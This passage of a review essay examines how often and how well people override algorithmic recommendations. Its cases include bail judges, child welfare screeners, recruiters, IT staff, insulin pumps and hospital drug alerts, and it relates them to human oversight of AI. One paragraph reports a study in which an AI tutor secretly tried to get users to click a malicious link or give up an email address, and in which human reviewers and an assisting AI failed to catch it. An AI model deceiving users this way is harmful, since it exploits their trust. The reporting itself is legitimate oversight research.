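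To learn what did matter, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. They classed judges with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm as low-skill and the rest as high-skill. This definition of high skill is generous, since it includes a judge with an 80% chance of being worse than the algorithm. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

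The high-skill and low-skill judges treated the facts behind the score almost identically. When the researchers modelled each group's decisions from those facts alone, the two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, much as the aluminium salespeople's prices earned less than a model of their own pricing would have. The groups therefore seem to differ in how they used private information.

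Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people with an aggravating factor in the report, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addictions and finances, while low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

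Some private information is merely distracting. Judges occasionally saw a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release from an earlier case. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants, then returned to normal. High-skill judges barely changed, although the difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant.

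A judge's experience, gender, political party and law degree made no significant difference to performance, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Banning overrides would probably have reduced misconduct in this city, but it would also have lost what the best judges added. Even fewer judges would improve on a better algorithm. The share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95% when they were compared with a machine-learning model built from the same facts.

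### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson studied its effects in more than one million criminal cases, and the American Judges Association published her abstract in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017). Judges significantly changed how they set bail at first, but the number of people they released rose only a little. The changes eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits.

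This is the closest public-sector match to a refinery that installs an advanced controller and later finds the operators working around it. The law still required the assessment, so a log of whether the tool was in use would not have shown the change, as with a clamped controller.

It is less clear that Kentucky lost anything when its judges drifted back to their old routine, because missed court dates and crime before trial had risen along with releases. Some judges may have noticed the increase and become more careful, or they may simply have preferred the old routine.

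Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar decline in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. The tool's influence on sentences shrank over time. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following it consistently would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumes that the people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which selective labels make doubtful.

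Recommendations can strongly affect close calls. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably a judge who followed official advice to release a defendant is easier to defend if the defendant then commits a crime.

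If so, we would expect judges to follow recommendations to detain more closely when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election followed them more closely just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so a large temporary drop in overrides of these recommendations brought little measurable gain in safety.

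*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises an earlier paper by Albright, which found that judges in Kentucky overrode a tool's low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced.

### Two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant on age and eight items of criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Researchers have tested the PSA in two randomised trials, in which judges saw it in some cases but not others.

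The first took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a 30-month assignment period began in 2017, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The judge there chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed its interim data. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a larger trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The percentages below follow from the counts and shares in the two papers, with "release" meaning release without cash bail:

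| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge agreed with the PSA without seeing it | 70% | 42% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA after seeing it | 76% | 48% |
| Recommendations to release that judges overrode | 11% | 72% |
| Recommendations against release that judges overrode | 48% | 16% |

The last two rows cover only cases in which the judge saw the PSA. In Dane County most overrides made the decision more lenient, while in Utah about nine in ten made it stricter. Yet showing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. An adherence rate of 76% looks like considerable influence, but the judge in Dane County would have agreed with the PSA 70% of the time anyway. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the share of recommendations followed in the trial, but that was the rate of agreement when the judge hadn't seen them.)

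Randomisation allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to compare error rates despite the selective labels problem. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends or misses court, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved if released. Only the first is visible. But everyone who would have behaved if released either got a signature bond or had to post cash bail, so

$$\text{errors} = \text{released and misbehaved} + \text{would behave} - \text{released and behaved}$$

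Nobody knows what share of defendants would behave if released. But the PSA was randomly assigned to cases, so that share should be the same in both groups, and it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The calculation also requires that the PSA affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

The judge made about as many errors with the PSA as without it, and the difference was not significant. That is unsurprising if the tool changed only about six decisions in a hundred, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if judges followed the PSA more closely.

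Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done by itself. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided, so they could only calculate a range. It was narrow enough to show that, for missed court dates and new violent crime, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge had its help. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse.

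This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. The studies covered different tools and courts, and they also compared judges with the algorithm in different ways. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, so it wasn't penalized for being too strict or too lenient. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged. These were stricter than the judge's decisions, since the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%.

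If recommendations are too strict, an override towards release can help even when the judge has no special insight. For example, if 30% of a group of defendants recommended for cash bail would misbehave once released, releasing one of them at random corrects an error 70% of the time and creates one 30% of the time. The judge's better record in Dane County may therefore reflect a better threshold rather than any particular skill at spotting who is dangerous.

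That calculation treats an unnecessary cash bail as equal in harm to a crime or a missed hearing. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes harmful enough.

Utah judges may have had some reason to be stricter than the PSA recommended. When judges saw the PSA and it recommended release, 14.8% of the people who got cash bail anyway were rearrested within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released. But these are raw figures. Some people with cash bail spent part of that time in jail, where they couldn't be rearrested, and the bail itself may have changed how others behaved.

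Imai and colleagues argue that even a perfect prediction of who would offend wouldn't settle whether cash bail was right. They divide defendants into those who would not offend either way, those who would offend only without cash bail, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend only with cash bail. Imposing cash bail prevents a crime only in the second group. A conventional risk score rates the second and third groups equally high, so a judge who releases someone in the third group without cash bail has overridden an accurate prediction without causing extra crime.

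### How much the tools have changed

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed studies published up to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In one meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, imprisonment and reoffending were lower after courts adopted such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and they called for longer studies of how overriding changes over time.

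Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work the review describes, found much larger gains in a simulation, where a machine-learning algorithm could reduce crime before trial by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. Overrides don't explain the whole gap between those figures and the results in real courts, because the simulation used a more sophisticated model than the simple scores that nearly all courts have, and in Dane County the simple score would have done worse than the judge.

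The simple scores are not very accurate. Researchers measure their accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who later misbehaves has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Studies of six tools used before trial found values between 64% and 73%. Judges therefore have plenty of wrong recommendations to correct, but most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong.

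### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at telling which scores were wrong. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used government records to predict the risk that a child would be reported again or removed from home, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the program marked the call for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override that.

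A software fault then caused the program to read some facts in the records as zero. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county later recalculated the scores the program should have shown. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used both sets of scores to study 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. The fault let them study errors that nobody could ethically have created on purpose.

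When the faulty score was too high, the workers caught some of the errors, but fewer than half. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls that the program had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all calls marked as mandatory.

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have been marked as mandatory about equally often whatever score the program displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

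The investigations suggest the workers were right to step in. Among the investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, the county accepted more than half for services. It accepted 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Selective labels limit this evidence too, since the county learned nothing comparable about the families it never visited.

The workers may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. Someone who read the file, formed her own opinion and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. But the workers didn't ignore the program altogether. After its introduction, the investigation rate for calls that belonged in the mandatory group rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The workers seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

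In this study, a "wrong" score is one that the program would not have produced with the right data, not necessarily a wrong prediction about a child. The workers could see the records that the program had misread, as well as the call itself, so they had facts that were missing from its calculation. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a harder task, because their algorithm had no known fault of this kind and they had to improve on its forecast of what a stranger would do in the following months. People who are good at correcting a system's data may therefore still be bad at improving its predictions.

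De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. They leave open whether someone hired afterwards would do as well. The display may also have helped, because it showed only a score and not the facts behind it. Listing those facts might have exposed the fault immediately, or it might have led workers to think they no longer needed to open the records.

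## Why people override in laboratory experiments, and whether they pick the right cases

Court and hotline records show what people did with a recommendation but seldom why, and in many cases nobody will ever know what the right decision was. Experimenters can choose questions with known answers and randomly assign what each person sees, so they can check whether each override was right and test explanations for why people override.

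### Losing confidence after an error

The best-known explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if a person would make bigger ones. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) coined the term and reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

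One group began by making 15 predictions and learning the right answers. A second group saw the model's predictions with the right answers, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for the next ten students or on the model's.

People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it predict better than they did. Three of the other experiments had similar results. In two of these, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, they chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Seeing the human forecaster make mistakes did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

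The effect of seeing the model perform could be fairly modest. In the larger airline experiment, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

Some loss of confidence was also justified. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, when it actually got six. Those who had watched it still expected 15. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's, and the confidence ratings support this. But people who had made predictions themselves also halved their estimate of how many they would get exactly right, from about 17 to 8, when they actually got two. They seem to have learned from both kinds of mistake, but to have lost confidence mainly in the model.

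Later experiments show that people don't dislike algorithms in general. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, summarise experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. National security professionals discounted both kinds of advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. The result for laypeople fits the 2015 experiments, where most people chose the model if they knew nothing about its performance.

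The admissions officers made one choice for a whole batch of students, much as an operator puts a controller in manual for the rest of a shift. These experiments help explain why people stop using a system, but they don't show whether people who keep using it override the right decisions.

### Trust and self-confidence

In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people chose between automatic and manual control in a simulated pasteurisation plant. They compared how much people trusted the plant's three automatic controllers with how confident they were in their own manual control. People generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. Trust and self-confidence, together with each person's bias, accounted for 61% to 87%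 of the variation in how much people used the controllers.

The same comparison, between confidence in the model and confidence in oneself, explains much of what happened in the admissions experiment. On a five-point scale, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 and in themselves at 2.7. Among those who had seen both sets of predictions, the two ratings were almost identical. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so people tended to reject the model once they no longer trusted it more than themselves.

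Self-confidence can also change the choice by itself. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, all 206 participants saw both their own predictions and the model's. Some earned money for every prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within five or keep their average error low. People with the easy target were more confident in themselves but no more or less confident in the model, and they were less likely to choose it, although they would still have earned more by doing so.

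Choosing by trust and self-confidence works well only if both feelings match actual performance. In the business-student task, the model's predictions correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53 and people's predictions at only 0.16, but people who had seen both were about equally confident in each.

### Letting people adjust the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. They asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model unchanged and not using it at all. In a second group, people who chose the model could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a third, they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions. A fourth group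 saw the model's predictions and could use them as they liked.

People were much more likely to choose the model if they could change its predictions, and they performed better as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the change they could make hardly mattered. In a third, people who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

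Dietvorst and colleagues didn't expect the adjustments to help, since earlier research had found that they often make forecasts worse. They thought some loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if people would otherwise reject the model altogether. The 10-percentile limit on people's adjustments also caps the damage, because nobody can add more than 10 percentiles to the model's error.

The same limit would be dangerous on an emergency stop. If a model is wrong by 60 percentiles and a person may correct it by only 10, an error of at least 50 percentiles remains.

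### When people and AI do worse together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on joint decisions published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% range 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did worse on decision-making tasks, while results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

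People and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better performer, but better than the people alone when the people were. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it.

Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because the combination can fail it and still do much better than people on their own. But it is the right comparison when deciding whether to let people override an AI that is already better than they are. The algorithm did better than most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, and those judges' overrides made the results worse.

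### Help from an AI that may be wrong

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older and simpler systems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people alongside GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by another AI. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of a few paid raters was right 49.9% of the time.

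The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for deciding whose answer to use would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule Xu and colleagues could build from the AI's and the raters' confidence reached 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

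They then tried to help the raters on the questions where the AI was least confident. New raters saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions of this kind, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Raters without help | Raters shown two AI answers | Gain in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

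The gain was statistically significant only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, 61% of responses still followed its suggestions. Some of these responses were correct, because the AI's second suggestion could be right when its main answer was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the raters relied on the AI too much.

That may be true, but on average the wrong answers did not make the raters less accurate than they were without help. The difference between the two gains, about 12 points, could also plausibly be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the two ranges gives a standard error of about 7. The results show more clearly that displaying the AI's answers did little to help people catch its errors.

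A second form of help split each question into smaller ones and sent people the ones the AI was unsure about. This worked for questions that required looking up several separate facts, but it failed on every deception case in the test. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The assisting AI split the case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to override its judgment on that point.

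People and the AI missed different kinds of deception. In conversations with such tutors, people noticed attempts to coax a researcher's email address out of the user, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. There were few cases, but they suggest that the type of threat might be a better guide than the AI's confidence to whether a person or the AI should decide. The raters were not specialists, and experts might have caught more.

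### Better AI and less careful reviewers

A reviewer may fail to catch errors because checking takes effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model in which a reviewer can either accept the AI's advice or spend effort to learn the right answer for certain. The reviewer checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the ratio of the effort of checking to the value of a right decision.

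Suppose the effort of checking a case is worth 10% of that value. If the AI is right 75% of the time and every case looks equally doubtful, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 95%, the reviewer stops checking, and 5% of the decisions are wrong. The better AI has led to worse decisions, although the effort saved is worth more than the value lost to errors. In this model, someone who underestimates the AI makes better decisions because distrust leads them to check more. This assumes that checking always reveals the truth, but the admissions officers who rejected the algorithm had nothing better to replace it with.

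Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 CVs and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The CVs described real people who had taken a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. At random, recruiters got no AI, one that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or one that was always right. He told them how accurate theirs was and let them practise with it. The results below combine his reported averages and effects for the last 32 CVs:

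| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI. So the difference came mainly from the weaker AI making people take more time. The number of clicks on each CV, the study's other measure of effort, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

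The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the two groups differed by about one percentage point, well within chance. The difference was borderline significant on a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

The comparison with the AI alone is much clearer: these recruiters overrode too much, whatever effort they saved. Those with the 85%-accurate AI were right about 74% of the time, so always following it would have avoided roughly two in five of their errors. Even those with the perfect AI overrode it often enough to get about 15% of the applicants wrong.

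It is hard to calculate how well the recruiters chose their overrides. Dell'Acqua reports that those whose AI was 75% accurate followed its advice only 53% of the time. If they rejected the other 47% and were still right on 75% of applicants, they must have caught nearly all of the AI's errors. That is hard to believe of people who got 28% of applicants wrong without help, so the measure of following advice may not correspond exactly to the yes-or-no decision.

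### Experience and accountability

Allen and Choudhury recorded both kinds of mistake more directly, at a large Indian technology company. Its IT support staff fix recurring faults by following sets of instructions called "runbooks", and finding the right one among more than 7,000 can take half an hour. A new tool suggested runbooks and could carry out the one a worker chose. In a four-hour session, 153 staff worked on 1,224 tickets, half with the tool and half by hand. Nobody told them that the tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time.

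Overall, the tool made no clear difference. Staff resolved 70% of tickets with it and 68% by hand. But those with up to three years' experience did 21 percentage points worse with the tool, and those with seven to nine years did 20 points better. People with ten or more years did about equally well either way. Staff with four to six years seemed to do 16 points better with the tool, but the gain disappeared when the comparison included only the first time each person saw a ticket.

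The staff rejected the tool's first suggestion on 17.8% of tickets. They rejected a right suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and a wrong one on 3.6%, so only 20% of their overrides were correct. They accepted a wrong suggestion on another 6.2% of tickets, which means they caught 37% of the tool's errors. As a result, they ended up with the right runbook on 80% of tickets, compared with 90% for the tool's first suggestion.

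Most of the rejections of good advice were tickets that staff "released" to be done by hand later. The experiment counted these as unresolved, but on an ordinary day they would have taken longer and probably been fixed. Following a wrong runbook could do more damage than that delay. At 20% precision, one override in five rejects a wrong suggestion, so these overrides prevent as much harm as they cause if accepting a wrong suggestion is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

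Experienced staff gave a similar reason in interviews. They worried that a runbook might take down a key server or disturb connected systems, and felt that they would have to answer for the result. Plant operators also answer for what the controller does. Allen and Choudhury think accountability is hard to observe in a laboratory, where nobody has to explain a failed server.

Allen and Choudhury also found that beginners tended to release harder tickets, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve. The most experienced staff released tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted. The researchers attribute the beginners' releases to inability and the veterans' to aversion. The veterans might also have been judging how much damage a mistake would do, which doesn't depend on how long a ticket takes to resolve.

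### Overriding too much and too little

The IT staff and the raters who worked with GPT-5-mini made opposite mistakes, although they were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong:

| | IT support staff | Raters shown two AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 90% | 38% |
| Share of wrong advice rejected | 37% | 39% |
| Share of right advice rejected | 16% | 23% |
| Right advice rejected, per 100 decisions | 14 | 9 |
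| Wrong advice accepted, per 100 decisions | 6 | 38 |

The comparison is rough because the raters saw two suggestions and the IT staff could choose from a list. But both groups rejected fewer than four in ten wrong suggestions. The IT staff mostly overrode too much because their tool was usually right, so even a fairly low rate of false overrides produced more mistakes than the staff corrected. The raters mostly overrode too little because they saw only the questions the AI was least sure about, and it was wrong on most of them.

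When raters rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29% of the time, so encouraging them to override more would have had limited value. This matters less for a person who only has to block a dangerous action, because stopping it may be enough.

The AI's reliability therefore affects which mistake is more common, but so do people's habits. People are likely to override too much after watching a system fail, especially if they feel able to do the work themselves or expect blame for accepting bad advice. They are likely to override too little when checking is tedious and a plausible answer is already on the screen. Xu and colleagues noticed that people could take even a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on long, tiring questions that a careful person could have answered alone.

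The remedies can work against each other. Hiding an AI's past errors might reduce people's aversion to it, but would also remove a reason to check its work. Making a reviewer personally liable for every missed error would encourage checking, but would probably also lead to many needless rejections.

### Short tasks and small stakes

In the first admissions experiment, choosing the wrong forecaster cost people 40 cents on average. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20. These stakes may be too small to make people check carefully, and they don't resemble the threat of an explosion or a lost job. Higher stakes could make people more alert or more afraid to go against the official advice, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

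The length of these experiments matters too. The IT trial lasted four hours, and staff showed no sign of learning to use or trust the tool in that time. In a plant or an AI company, somebody may watch a reliable system for months before it does anything dangerous. Their attention could fade, or a single visible failure could make them switch from approving everything to rejecting everything.

Errors were also common in most of these tasks. A recruiter whose AI was 85% accurate saw about five wrong recommendations in 32 CVs. Like the retail trials, these experiments can't show how people deal with dangers that almost never occur. A test in which 1,053 people reviewed commands from an AI agent is closer to overseeing AI, but measuring how often people catch rare dangers requires either a very long record or dangerous cases planted on purpose.

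## Safety records that can be set against override rates

A log that runs for years can include harm too rare to turn up in a four-hour experiment. Process plants keep such logs, but Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing the unexpected* that plants rarely analyse the manual interventions they record, and that little research has explored these interventions as possible indicators of safety. Better records exist for insulin pumps, hospital prescribing, airliners and self-driving test cars. Each of these fields has counts of how often people override an automated system, as well as measurements of harm.

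### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over the years, and too much can quickly push blood sugar low enough to make someone pass out.

An automated insulin system is a wearable control loop in which a sensor measures glucose under the skin, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that manufacturers call most of these systems "hybrid" because the program adjusts the background supply and adds corrections, but the user must still enter a dose for each meal. Some of the programs use model predictive control, as refineries do. When a user switches the automation off, the pump goes back to a preset rate and she makes any corrections herself.

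Doctors measure the result as time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. Trials in adults and children have found that the automation increases time in range and reduces low blood sugar. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* reports a trial for which researchers in Cambridge and Graz recruited 31 adults in 2016. The participants used the automated system for four weeks and their usual pump for another four, in random order. This design is particularly useful because it compares each person with themselves, so a careful person's good habits count equally for both systems.

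Data from ordinary users lack that protection. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 people for a year after they started using one system. The median user spent 94.2% of the time in automation, and the figure didn't change significantly over the year, whereas engineers describe a decline for advanced control in refineries. But the analysis covered only people who uploaded more than 12 months of data after starting, so it left out anyone who gave up on the system in the first year.

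*The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* gives results for a larger group of more than 100,000 users of a rival system in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. On average, these users spent 90% of the time in automation and 72.3% in the target blood sugar range, with 2.0% below it. The averages are consistent with the trial results, but they can't show whether people who override less have better blood sugar, because that requires comparing users with each other.

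Such a comparison would be hard to make with users like these, because they hardly differ in how much they use the automation. The middle half of Breton and Kovatchev's users had it on 90.1% to 96.4% of the time. Suppose automation raises time in range by 10 percentage points over manual control, and people switch it off at random times. Time in range would then be only about 0.6 percentage points higher (0.063 × 10) for a user at the top of that middle group than for one at the bottom.

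Other differences between users are much bigger. In *Real-World Evidence Analysis of a Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, which covers 1,805 users, those aged 22 to 64 spent 74.2% of the time in range. The same paper cites a study in which people aged 60 or over spent 79.9% of the time in range. That gap is about nine times the 0.6 points, so even a small tendency for older people to leave the automation on could outweigh its real effect in a comparison between users.

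Habits could do the same. Someone who replaces her sensor on time and enters her meals before eating gives the program what it needs to keep running. She would probably also have good blood sugar with an ordinary pump. A correlation between time in automation and time in range would credit the automation with some of her diligence. (It would also count a failed sensor as if the user had decided to take over.)

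Time in automation also doesn't show which settings users chose. Among the 100,000 users, the best results were associated with the lowest glucose target and the shortest setting for how long a dose stays active. Among the more than 20,000 users of the system that Breton and Kovatchev studied, those with more aggressive settings had more time in range and, to a lesser degree, more time below it. A nervous user can therefore leave the automation on all day but set it so cautiously that it does less, much as an operator clamps a controller.

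### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a medicine by computer, a program checks the order against the patient's record and may display an alert, for example if the patient is allergic to the medicine or takes another drug that interacts with it. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert.

Doctors override most alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

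In some of these overrides, the doctor largely agreed with the warning. Doctors in Medina most often explained an override by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and orders a blood test to check for harm has taken the warning seriously, although the log records an override. The doctors may not always have done what they said they would.

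Making overrides harder doesn't necessarily stop them. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors could override an alert only after a pharmacist explained the danger and gave them a password. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. They couldn't have done so by reflex, so a high override rate isn't always a sign of inattention.

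In most of the reviewed studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether overrides had been appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Agreement between reviewers was very high, with scores between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were checking the doctors' reasons against guidelines, and whether a decision was reasonable doesn't determine whether the patient was harmed.

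The override rate says very little about what the reviewers will conclude. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors overrode two types of alert almost equally often:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose too high for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

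A hospital manager who saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the allergy and kidney alerts differently. There should probably be fewer allergy alerts, since doctors have good grounds to dismiss most of them. For the kidney alerts, doctors' prescribing needs attention.

Even the prescribers who override alerts most often may usually be right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts about drug interactions in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors and other prescribers still accepted only 40% of the remaining 24,849. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks, most often a sharp fall in blood pressure.

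### When overriding 90% of alerts is sound

Suppose a hospital's program displays 1,000 alerts, of which only 50 warn of a real danger. If doctors heed 100 alerts, including 45 of the 50 real warnings, their override rate is 90% and they dismiss five real warnings. If they heed 100 alerts at random, the rate is still 90%, but they dismiss about 45 real warnings.

A 90% override rate proves that doctors dismissed valid alerts only if more than 10% of alerts are valid. If a share $v$ of alerts are valid and doctors override a share $r$ of all alerts, then the valid alerts they dismissed are at least $r + v - 1$ of the total. With 20% valid alerts and a 90% override rate, that is at least 10% of all alerts, or half of the valid ones. With 5% valid alerts, the bound is below zero, so doctors could have dismissed none of the valid alerts, all of them, or any share in between.

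Hospitals have largely chosen this situation. A program that warns of every conceivable interaction will miss few dangers but produce many false alarms, and doctors are expected to separate these from the valid alerts. Poly and colleagues connect such programs with alert fatigue, in which people see so many useless warnings that they stop reading them. The false alarms that justify a high override rate can also lead doctors to override valid alerts.

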